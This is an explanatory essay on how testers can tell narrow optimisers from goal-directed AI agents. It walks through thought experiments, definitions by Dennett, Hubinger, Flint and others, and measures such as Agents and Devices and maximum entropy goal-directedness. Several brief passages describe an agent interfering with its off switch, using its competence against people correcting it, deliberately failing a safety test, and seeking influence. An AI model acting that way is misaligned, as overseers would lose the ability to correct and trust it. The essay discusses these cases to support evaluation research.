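# How to tell a narrow optimiser from a goal-directed AI agent

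## What separates a narrow optimiser from a goal-directed agent

A narrow optimiser is an AI system that scores well at its training task but does not keep pursuing an outcome outside that task's domain. A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their effects and adjusts them when circumstances change, so that it keeps pursuing the same outcome. For more than fifty years, psychologists have drawn a similar distinction between habits, which are quick and easy but rigid, and goal-directed action, which takes more effort but adapts when the surroundings change. In AI safety the question is mostly practical, because people want to know how a system that behaves well wherever they have tried it will behave elsewhere.

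Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difference with two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first uses minimax. It lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these endings, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, and chooses the move whose worst case is best. Pomona College's lecture slides, *lec20 adversarial search*, note that this assumption is safe, since an opponent who plays badly leaves the program no worse off. The second program looks up its move in a table that lists a move for every position. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so the table need not be very long. If the table's entries are right, the two programs play identically.

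Shah then reverses the winning rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Given the new rule, the minimax program reverses how it scores finished games and still plays perfectly. The table gives the same moves as before, so anyone using it loses to an attentive opponent.

The minimax program adapts to the reversal because it takes the rules as an input. A minimax program with "three in a row wins" fixed in its code would go on making lines after the reversal and lose just as quickly as the table. It would still be pursuing an outcome, but not the one its owner intended. To tell it from the table, a tester would have to change something else, for instance by giving both programs a larger board, where the search could still find lines but the table would have no entries. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when training produces a system that competently pursues the wrong outcome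 in new settings.

Under the ordinary rules, both of Shah's programs have the same policy. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that determines what a system does given what it observes. The table is that policy written out in full, while minimax computes it afresh each turn. If the two programs had been learned, ordinary games would be their training distribution, meaning the range of situations a system meets in training and how often each occurs. No score from within that distribution could distinguish the two programs. Unlike the table, minimax has a world model, which is information inside a system that predicts what follows from each action in each state. Here, that information is the rules of the game.

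A goal is an outcome that a system pursues, and a candidate goal is one that a tester has written down beforehand as a possible goal of the system. Saying that the table-reader has the goal of playing the moves in its table predicts nothing new, and any program can be described this way. Shah excludes "goals" of this sort, along with odd ones such as choosing actions that begin with the letter A, though he admits that he has no theory of where the line falls. A system also need not share its makers' aims, so the table-reader may not have the goal of winning even though whoever worked out the table's entries presumably did.

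"Optimiser" has two common meanings that people often confuse. A program that finds the best solution to a set of equations optimises by running a search, while a person optimises by pushing their surroundings towards some state. A system can do either without the other. The equation solver searches but only prints an answer, while a simple learning program that stores one number for each situation and action can steer its environment without searching. The term "narrow optimiser" covers both kinds of system, including this simple learning program, as long as they score well at their task and don't pursue an outcome outside that task. An agent is a system that acts on an environment, and calling it "goal-directed" is a stronger claim.

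### Two ways of being narrow

The lookup table is narrow because its responses fail outside the situations someone prepared them for. Trained networks can show a milder form of the same weakness. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes neural networks that choose chess moves without searching ahead. One of them, with 9 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2054 Elo. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on each player's home rank, its rating against other programs was 1539. If the two ratings lay on a single scale, a player 515 points behind would expect to score about one point in twenty against the stronger player. The network must have learned more than a list of positions to play at 1539, but much of its strength depended on a familiar starting position.

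Language models are harder to classify. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests whether their play at noughts and crosses comes from memorised positions. One version of the game replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. Another recast it as a puzzle on a magic square, a grid of numbers whose lines all have the same sum. Each model played 100 games per version and switched sides halfway. The disguises made little difference to the results, which is evidence against recall of familiar-looking boards. The models may still have relied on memory, because their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game from its rules, and they could then have translated the position and recalled a move. The disguises also left the winning rule unchanged, so the experiment is a less demanding test than Shah's reversal.

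A chess engine is narrow for a different reason. It may search extremely well, but it represents nothing outside its closed domain. According to Kopec and Marsland (2001), every search method needs a world model (with the current state, other possible states and a goal state), a set of operators that turn one state into another, and a control strategy. The search can reach only what these describe. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) explains that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, decides by simulating the game forward, which it can do because it knows exactly what the board will look like after each move. Its model doesn't include the computer that runs it, and it has no operators for keeping the power on or distracting the opponent, so it spends all its computing time on chess, however much it gets.

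Any program is also a physical process that affects the machine it runs on, and some people object that this boundary therefore does not hold. These side effects are a reason to be careful about what a program can reach, but they do not give the chess engine goals concerning its computer. A program that solves equations is different from one that selects its outputs for their effects on the machine, and may well be better at solving equations.

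Testers have to look for brittleness and closure in different places. Small changes inside the domain are enough to expose a brittle player. The same changes would make an engine that has the rules of Fischer random chess look flexible, because it can search from a shuffled starting position as well as from the usual one. Its narrowness only shows when something outside the game would help it win and it has no way to represent that fact.

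### Four questions that come apart

Calling a system goal-directed can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them one at a time:

- Selection: does the system select actions for their outcomes?
- Persistence: does it keep doing so when the setting changes?
- Orientation: can it find out, in an environment it has not met before, how things work and what it can achieve there?
- Influence: does it acquire or keep resources, access, options or its own continued operation because they help with a further goal?

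A satellite navigator shows selection without much persistence. It compares routes by arrival time and even steers drivers round a traffic jam, but with an old map it will send them to a bridge that no longer exists. It still compares routes correctly, and it cannot detect that its map is wrong.

An agent can pursue a goal consistently in a rearranged environment that it sees completely, yet do poorly in one it has to explore. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on a fully visible grid, one step at a time. They then rotated the grid, mirrored it, transposed it or swapped start and goal, all of which leave the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the agent moved. But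 when language-model agents could see only part of a grid, even frontier models did poorly and retraced their steps needlessly. It is hard to tell whether such failures come from lack of ability or lack of persistence, which is partly why the researchers used fully visible grids.

A system can also be good at orienting itself while having hardly any other goal. For example, a robot might map every building it enters and never use the maps. It would be good at finding its bearings, but we could infer little from that about what else it might pursue.

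Influence needs separate treatment for a similar reason. Shah regards the pursuit of power and resources as a consequence of long-term goal-directed behaviour, not its definition, since power is useful for a great many goals and does not identify any one of them. Whether an agent seeks power also depends on what its goal is. A very capable agent whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain influence, and an agent with a small, short task might find nothing worth gaining. A trading program, on the other hand, could gain influence without seeking it if its designers built it to trade well and it accumulated money with no grasp of what money does in the world. General arguments that capable agents seek power therefore do not remove the need to check the particular system.

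All four answers come in degrees. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a short forum exchange, suggests as a rule of thumb that a thing is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and past different obstacles. By that standard AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ranks high because it always plays to win. A raw language model ranks lower because a different opening prompt can send it in a quite different direction. Mixed cases are common. When Arghal and colleagues put a key on the grid with no door for it to open, their agent still reached the goal in nearly 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. The agent was pursuing the goal, but it also seems to have had something like a habit of picking up keys.

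### Criteria already proposed

Researchers had listed the characteristics of goal-directedness well before these experiments. In a 2021 literature review, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman identified five criteria that the literature seems to require of a good definition, without vouching for each one. Richard Ngo asked what abilities a goal-directed system would need, and lists six traits, treating each as a spectrum. He says a calculator probably has none of them, while most animals have several to some extent.

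| Criterion or trait | What it requires | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals (Shimi, Campolo and Collman) | Not every mathematical ranking of outcomes counts as a goal, since some ranking fits any behaviour | Selection |
| Explainability (the same) | Goals predict the system better than a mechanical account does, and increasingly so as goal-directedness rises | Selection, persistence |
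| Generalisation (the same) | Behaviour adapts to changes in the environment | Persistence, orientation |
| Far-sightedness (the same) | The system takes account of more distant consequences | Selection, influence |
| Competence (the same) | A minimum of ability to reach the goal, and efficiency that rises with goal-directedness | Selection |
| Self-awareness (Ngo) | The system understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Orientation, influence |
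| Planning (Ngo) | It considers many possible courses of action, some of them long | Selection |
| Consequentialism (Ngo) | It judges plans by the value of their outcomes | Selection |
| Scale (Ngo) | Effects far away in space and time alter its choices | Influence |
| Coherence (Ngo) | Its parts work towards one plan | Selection, persistence |
| Flexibility (Ngo) | It revises plans as circumstances change | Persistence, orientation |

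The right-hand column is uneven. Most entries concern selection and persistence, and neither list directly covers how a system learns its way around an unknown environment, although flexibility presupposes some of that. The lists cover only the preconditions for seeking influence. For example, a system that takes no account of next year has little reason to save for it, and one with no notion of itself has no reason to avoid being switched off. A system could meet all the preconditions and still not seek influence, so a high score on the lists does not show that it does.

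An agent can be goal-directed without being very competent. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found that most writers require only a minimum of competence, enough for the goal to show in the agent's behaviour. A weak chess player is trying to win just as a strong one is, and a test that counts only victories would miss the weak player's goal.

### The intentional stance

Explainability goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. This is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it, but the method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought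 to believe and want, given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

This strategy works well on a chess computer. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and assuming that the computer wants to win narrows the prediction to those. Dennett claims, controversially, that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

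Dennett saw that if anything whose behaviour can be predicted from beliefs and desires counts as an agent, then everything might count. The lectern in his lecture room could pass for a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate. It has at most half a dozen belief-like states, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Dennett then imagines adding an eye, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its inner workings could do. When such a system is put in a changed environment, it registers the change and moves into a new state that works there.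 Rich and adaptable behaviour therefore limits what a system's inner workings can be.

Dennett insists that although anyone may choose to adopt the intentional stance, whether it predicts well is an objective fact. For AI safety, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how much sense it makes, given the available information, to consider a system an agent, instead of arguing over whether it is one.

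Shah's two programs show that the stance is useful as a test only when it is used to predict behaviour in altered games. In ordinary games, "it wants to win" predicts the lookup table as well as it predicts minimax. Ngo adds that the stance helps when we already have a fair idea of what something is likely to want, as we do with people and familiar machines, but we have no such starting point for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Formal versions of the stance compare explanations by goals with explanations by mechanism, but someone still has to supply the goals to compare.

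### What it does and how it is built

Dennett's criterion is based on what a system does, while structural criteria are based on how it works inside. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses a structural criterion. It counts a system as an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. The minimax program meets this criterion, but the lookup table doesn't, even during the ordinary games in which nobody could tell the two apart from their moves. A thermostat, which Dennett was willing to treat as a very poor sort of believer, doesn't meet it either.

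The structural definition could provide evidence that behaviour cannot, but it is hard to apply. It is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and Shah points out that many people are goal-directed without having a goal stored in their brains to consult when they choose. He concludes that internal search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step during training, arguably fits the definition too, although it makes no plans and few people would call it an agent.

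Arghal and colleagues identify two gaps in behavioural evidence. A system may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability to succeed, in which case its failures don't show what it was pursuing. And a system with goals its developers did not intend could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals. The second possibility is the main reason to examine a system's internals. Observing a lookup table or a chess engine in enough altered situations would probably be sufficient.

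### Predicting a system after deployment

The classification is useful in deployment, where systems face situations that nobody tried beforehand. Shah treats the claim that a system pursues a goal as a prediction about how it will behave in new circumstances. The standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. If it chooses its actions by whether they lead to the coffee arriving, and understands that it can't deliver coffee once someone has switched it off, we should expect it to interfere with the switch, even if no one reached for the switch in training.

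A brittle system will probably make mistakes when conditions change, but wider training and testing should catch many of them. For a search engine confined to a closed domain, the concern is what people connect to it, because new inputs and operators can widen the domain. A goal-directed agent may stay competent in situations the tests didn't cover, and may use that competence against people trying to correct it, so a clean record in familiar situations should reassure its owners less.

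The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Shah suspects that people sometimes assume a system is pursuing a goal because they don't know how it works, then apply that guess to extreme scenarios where they should be much less sure. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game *Dota 2* by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it was trained can predict that it has never met certain tricks, such as an opponent standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Knowing only that it plays to win would lead them to expect it to cope.

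## Fixing the system, the candidate goals and the predictions

Before running a test, a tester has to decide which system to test, which outcomes it might be pursuing and how it would behave if it were pursuing each one. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the results can fit a goal to almost any behaviour. According to *Defining optimization*, a web page on open problems in the theory of agents, no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, so the tester can't rely on one to settle these choices.

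### Where the system ends

A system built on a language model has at least four possible boundaries. The narrowest contains only the bare model, the trained network that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. The next adds the prompt, and the third adds the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The widest also includes the process that trained the model, which matters most when training continues after deployment.

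The lookup table for noughts and crosses shows how much can depend on what we count as the system. On its own, the table keeps losing after someone reverses the winning rule. Suppose we add a program that plays practice games and rewrites any entry that led to a loss. Together, the table and the program will lose for a while and then start winning under the new rule, and they would adapt again if the rule changed back. The combined system therefore keeps pursuing a win when the setting changes.

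A solver that only prints answers can become part of an agent in a similar way. In the discussion below Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), a commenter imagines someone writing out how the world works as a logical formula and asking a very powerful solver for the actions that would achieve some goal. The solver's algorithm need not change, but the solver, the formula and whatever carries out the actions now steer their surroundings together. When asked about a solver that finds such plans without executing them, the commenter leans towards calling it an ordinary solver. A tester therefore needs to know who or what acts on the system's outputs.

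A language model that pursues whatever goal its instructions give it will show no single goal across many prompts, but it may show one very consistently under a fixed prompt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, advise including the instruction in the target when assessing such agents. The candidate goal would then be "whatever the instruction asks for" for the bare model, and the particular outcome requested for the model with its prompt. A harness can also add abilities that the model lacks, such as keeping a record of places already visited. A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, can depend heavily on which harness it uses.

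Training can change what kind of system a model is. Another commenter on Skalse's post argues that a solver will not generally turn itself into an agent, but that a training procedure can turn it into one, so a model might be only a solver early in training and an agent later. A verdict therefore applies to only one version of a model. Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a trained model is itself an optimiser. There are then two optimisers, the training process and the model, and evidence about what one pursues may not hold for the other.

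Drawing the boundary too tightly can also give a component credit for what a larger system does. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* discusses definitions that count a system as optimising an outcome if the outcome would be much worse without the system, or with the system behaving at random. By that standard, Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, since he could not earn money without it. His later post on "Frankfurt-style" cases describes the opposite failure, in which a real optimiser does not meet the standard. If a robot guards a door while a second robot stands ready to take over, removing the first leaves the door just as well guarded, even though the first robot was pursuing that outcome. Removing a part to see what gets worse is therefore an unreliable way to find an agent's boundaries.

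By default, the tester should treat whatever the owner plans to deploy as the system. The tester should record the model version, the prompt, the tools, the memory and whether the system keeps learning, and keep these the same in every test. To find out which part is responsible for a result, the tester can repeat the test after changing only the model or only the scaffold.

### Selection and control

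The boundary also affects whether a tester finds any search going on. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski divides optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can try any of its options and gets feedback on each one, and only its final answer matters. A program that tests thousands of designs and keeps the best is doing selection. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile has to steer by its sensors as it flies, and every turn affects where it can go next. Some cases fall between the two. Someone choosing among slot machines can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but every win or loss counts, as in control.

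Real systems often combine selection and control, with one nested inside the other. A chess program is a controller during a game, because each move counts, but it picks its moves by selection among imagined continuations. A neural network that steers a robot may do no searching, even though the training process that produced it searched through a vast number of possible networks. Whether "the system" searches therefore depends on whether the tester counts training as part of it. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and that a game-playing program needs both.

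Selection is easier to assess than control because its options and scoring rule are explicit, so anyone can compare its answer with an option picked at random. A controller takes only one path, so to judge how well it did, we must decide what else could have happened, what aimless behaviour would have looked like and which outcome to score. An AI agent acting in the world is a controller, so its tester has to make all three decisions.

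### Stating a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer by a different route. Another is a sealed building site with builders, materials and a plan. If a visitor removes some walls at night, the builders replace them in the morning. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

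To use this account, a tester must say what the target is, where the system may start and which disturbances it should survive. Robustness always has limits. Flint notes that a self-driving car may cope with being in a different position on the road but not with changes to critical parts of its computer's memory.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets the definition, though few people would call it an optimiser. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case and compares it with a ball tended by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the unattended ball, but a capable robot would lift the ball over. The robot also makes the system easy to retarget, since a tiny change to its memory could send the ball to the top of the hill, while no comparably small change to the valley would. For a tester, reaching the target is therefore weak evidence unless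 the system reached it despite an obstacle.

Filan's bottle cap is a harder case for some definitions. The cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Flint answers that the capped bottle has no target set smaller than its basin, because the water starts inside and stays there. A drop placed outside does not return. A commenter on Filan's post imagines a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Left undisturbed, it would look the same as an ordinary cap until somebody tried to take it off.

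A review below Flint's post objects that the account leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas Flint's definition would also cover bacteria and runaway global warming. This seems right, and it means that a system can meet the definition without being able to learn about an unfamiliar environment. The reviewer also prefers a scale of better and worse outcomes to a fixed target set, which suits goals with no endpoint, such as making money.

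The choice of target can also make a test uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues define a score for how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing some goal. If the "goal" can be any preference over the system's own actions, every system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. The target should be something the output can affect, such as whether a file still exists or whether a customer gets a refund.

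### Rival goals and how finely to describe them

A result can only favour a candidate goal over some alternative, so the tester needs a list of rivals. It is hard to decide how much detail to put in each. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that heads for some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might or might not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal and get a different goal. For example, someone trying to win a tennis match may be trying to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a chosen model fits the system.

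MacDermott and colleagues found the problem even in a very small world, a grid of 40 squares. They enlarged the rewarded region from one square to as many as four. The best policy was to head for the nearest rewarded squares, so the agent looked strongly directed at those squares alone, a narrower goal than the one its reward specified. They also prove a result about goals that lie along a chain of causes. Suppose that, once we know whether the mouse got the cheese, knowing which direction it chose doesn't help us predict whether its hunger went away. Their score for "getting cheese" will then be at least as high as their score for "relieving hunger", even if the mouse is really after relief.

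The practical reply is to include only those distinctions that some test could reveal. Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions can serve as tests themselves:

| Rival goals | Change to make | Results that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| This piece of cheese, or any cheese | Replace the piece with another | The mouse ignores the new piece, or goes to it |
| Any cheese, or relief from hunger | Feed the mouse something else first | The mouse still goes to the cheese, or doesn't bother |
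| Eating cheese now, or having it for later | Delay the meal until the next day | The mouse ignores the cheese, or still claims it |
| Cheese, or anything yellow | Put white cheese in one place and a yellow block in another | The mouse goes to the cheese, or to the block |

If the mouse is in a simulation without hunger, no test there can separate "any cheese" from "relief from hunger", and the tester can treat them as one candidate. This doesn't refute Rajcic and Søgaard, who accept that such measures can be useful when people state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. But someone deciding whether to deploy a system mostly needs to know what it will do, and two goals that predict the same actions everywhere serve that purpose equally well. Goals that no test separated may still predict different actions in deployment, so the tester should note which candidates they merged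 and re-examine them if the system moves to a new setting.

Leaving out a candidate goal can be worse than describing one too coarsely. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score low only because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing. The list should include likely stand-ins for the intended goal, such as the colour of the cheese, and at least one explanation that involves no outcome, such as a fixed habit.

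### Writing down the predictions

In a simple example, a simulated mouse walks up a corridor to a T-junction, where it turns left or right. During training, its designers always put the cheese in the right arm. The trained mouse turns right 9 times in 10.

One hypothesis is that the mouse goes right with probability 0.9, and another is that it goes to the cheese with probability 0.9. The first describes a habit, and the second describes a goal that the mouse pursues with occasional mistakes. Both use the same error rate so that neither fits better merely because its error rate is more accurate.

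With the cheese on the right, both hypotheses predict a right turn 9 times in 10, so the training records don't support one over the other. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example is easier to judge, because its cheese is on the left half the time and a mouse that always turned right would miss it then. At the T-junction, the tester has to move the cheese to the left arm, where the habit still predicts 9 right turns in 10 but the goal predicts only 1.

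Other settings show where a hypothesis is incomplete. With no cheese in either arm, the habit hypothesis still predicts mostly right turns, but "goes to the cheese" predicts nothing until the tester adds what a cheese-seeking mouse does when there is none. Some settings are useless for distinguishing hypotheses. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it moves. A mouse seeking the black hole would then look the same as one wandering at random.

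The list should also include mixed hypotheses. Suppose the mouse follows its habit in half of its runs and goes for the cheese in the other half. With the cheese on the left, it would turn right half the time, just as a mouse choosing at random would. With the cheese on the right, it would turn right 9 times in 10, while a random mouse would do so only 5 times in 10, so the tester needs results from both settings.

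Each prediction also relies on assumptions about what the mouse can perceive, and the tester should write these down too. If a mouse seeking cheese cannot see or smell it from the junction, it would keep turning right after the cheese had moved, because that is where the cheese has always been. A tester who assumed the mouse could perceive the cheese from there would wrongly conclude that it was turning right out of habit.

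## What records of ordinary behaviour can show

The easiest way to test a system is to use existing records of its behaviour. Most deployed systems leave logs of their observations and actions, and a tester can check how well a candidate goal explains those logs. A good fit means little unless rival explanations fit worse, so published methods compare the goal with either mechanical rules or pure chance.

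### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's choice between the physical and the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the system has seen and done so far. They describe an agent by a function that it tries to maximise, and work out its actions from that function and a model of its environment. Any system can be described either way, and the calculation shows which kind of description better predicts the record of its behaviour.

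In their informal examples, a falling stone is better described mechanically. Someone could say that it wants to reach the ground, but they would still have to explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that can choose good moves without searching, falls clearly on the agent side, because a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

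To do the calculation, the tester lists the possible devices and gives each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each device gives the recorded actions some probability, and the weighted average of these probabilities is D. The tester does the same for the possible agents to get A. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two kinds, and Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | record) = ½A / (½A + ½D) = A / (A + D)

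If the agents make the recorded actions three times as probable as the devices do, the system is an agent with probability ¾.

The agents on the list can make mistakes. An agent with error rate ε takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action the rest of the time. The tester doesn't need to guess ε, because the method averages over every value from 0 to 1. Averaging weakens the evidence for an agent very little. Suppose each of ten steps has only one best action and the system takes it every time. The averaged agent would produce this record with probability 1/11, while choosing at random among four actions would produce it about once in a million tries.

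The weights are harder to choose. In principle, the devices could include every computer program, each with weight 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A predictor that uses these weights, known as Solomonoff's prior, quickly learns to predict any computable behaviour. But a program that contains a planner and a goal behaves exactly like an agent, and it is longer than a description of the goal only by the length of the planner. The odds in favour of an agent can then never rise above a fixed limit, however long the record.

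Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior instead, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Their scheme does not penalise agents for time spent planning, so this change could make everything look like an agent. They propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and assumes.

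### Six paths through a grid

The experiments used much shorter lists. A triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows more than a hundred trillion fixed rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The researchers made the triangle follow various paths and calculated how surprising each path was under the two kinds of description. They measured surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable under that description.

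| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then going to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
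| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The direct path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The path to the blue balloon wastes 30 steps but still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. A rule for turning at walls explains everything the wall-follower does, so an observer doesn't need to say that it wants to avoid them.

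For the path on which the target changed, the researchers let agents switch goals with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without this allowance, the surprise for an agent was 92.14, worse than the device's 64.49, so an agent that changed its goal would have been mistaken for a device.

The method gave the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device. However, assuming that all four moves were equally likely at every step gives a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than under either the device or the agent description. The method compares only those two descriptions, so a high probability for one doesn't mean that it describes the system well.

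*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that the method has been tested only in small grids. A more basic difficulty is that the method favours short descriptions. Shah's lookup table for noughts and crosses has thousands of entries, while "it plays to win" is a few words, so the method would probably favour the agent description if applied to a record of ordinary games. That description summarises those games well but would not predict the table's losses under the reversed rule.

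The result also depends on which devices the tester allows. If the devices in the grid could sense their position, one could hold a separate instruction for every square. Assuming a goal would predict the first trip to the balloon better, since the device would still have to learn each instruction. Over many trips along the same route, the device's predictions would approach the same accuracy, so each new trip would add less to the agent's lead.

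### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

This requires a model of what a system with that goal would do, including one that pursues the goal badly. For every level of success possible in the environment, the model uses the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy measures randomness, hence the name. Keeping everything else random avoids building in assumptions that the goal doesn't require.

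When the system can see the full state of its environment, these policies differ in a single number, β. At β = 0 the model acts at random. As β rises it chooses better actions more and more reliably, and at negative values it works against the goal. The measure is then:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln pᵦ(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here a is the action the system took in situation s, n is the number of actions it could have taken, and pᵦ(a | s) is the probability of a under the model. The sum covers every decision in one run, and E is the average over the system's runs.

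In the simplest case, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model then approaches the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If the mouse approaches every time, the model's fit keeps improving as β grows, and the probability tends to 1. In the limit, MEG is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

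If the mouse instead approaches 9 times in 10, the best model assigns approaching a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3. The average logarithm is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, and subtracting −0.693 gives 0.368. The same steps with a probability of 0.8 give 0.19, the value MacDermott and colleagues report.

| How often the mouse approaches the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 0.69 |
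| 9 times in 10 | ln 3 | 0.37 |
| 8 times in 10 | ln 2 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 10 | −ln 3 | 0.37 |

One mistake in ten nearly halves the score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 9 times in 10 scores as much as one that approaches it 9 times in 10, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that systems that do worse than chance can instead be given negative scores.

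They prove that the score has three properties:

- Doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the score unchanged. Some related methods lack this property. If a tester puts the utilities straight into the model without fitting β, doubling them changes the average logarithm for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, though the goal is still the same.
- The score is never below 0 or above the sum of ln n over all the decisions. Random behaviour scores 0, and a policy that is the only best one scores the maximum. Longer tasks have higher maximums, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable.
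- The score is 0 for any outcome that the system's decisions cannot influence.

The tester often doesn't know the exact goal. For example, they may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. They can then take the highest score among a set of possible utilities, or among all utilities that depend on a chosen variable.

### Computing the score

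The algorithm starts with a guess for β. It works backwards from the last step of the task to calculate how good each action is, allowing for mistakes in later actions too. It then compares the model's average utility with the system's, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse, until the two match. When the goal is known, the fit has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For an unknown goal, a neural network supplies the utilities, and the algorithm adjusts both the network and β. This search can stop before finding the best fit, so its result is only a lower bound.

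This calculation requires more than logs of what the system did. The tester must also be able to try other policies in the same environment to find out what a goal-pursuing system would have done there. In large environments, the calculation may also take too much computing power. MacDermott and colleagues regard their experiments as preliminary.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it an extra square up. The best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 for the true reward. A policy that replaced a tenth of its choices with random ones scored 2.4, and one that replaced half of them scored 0.20. These two policies scored 26.1 and 2.9 for the best-fitting utility found with a neural network.

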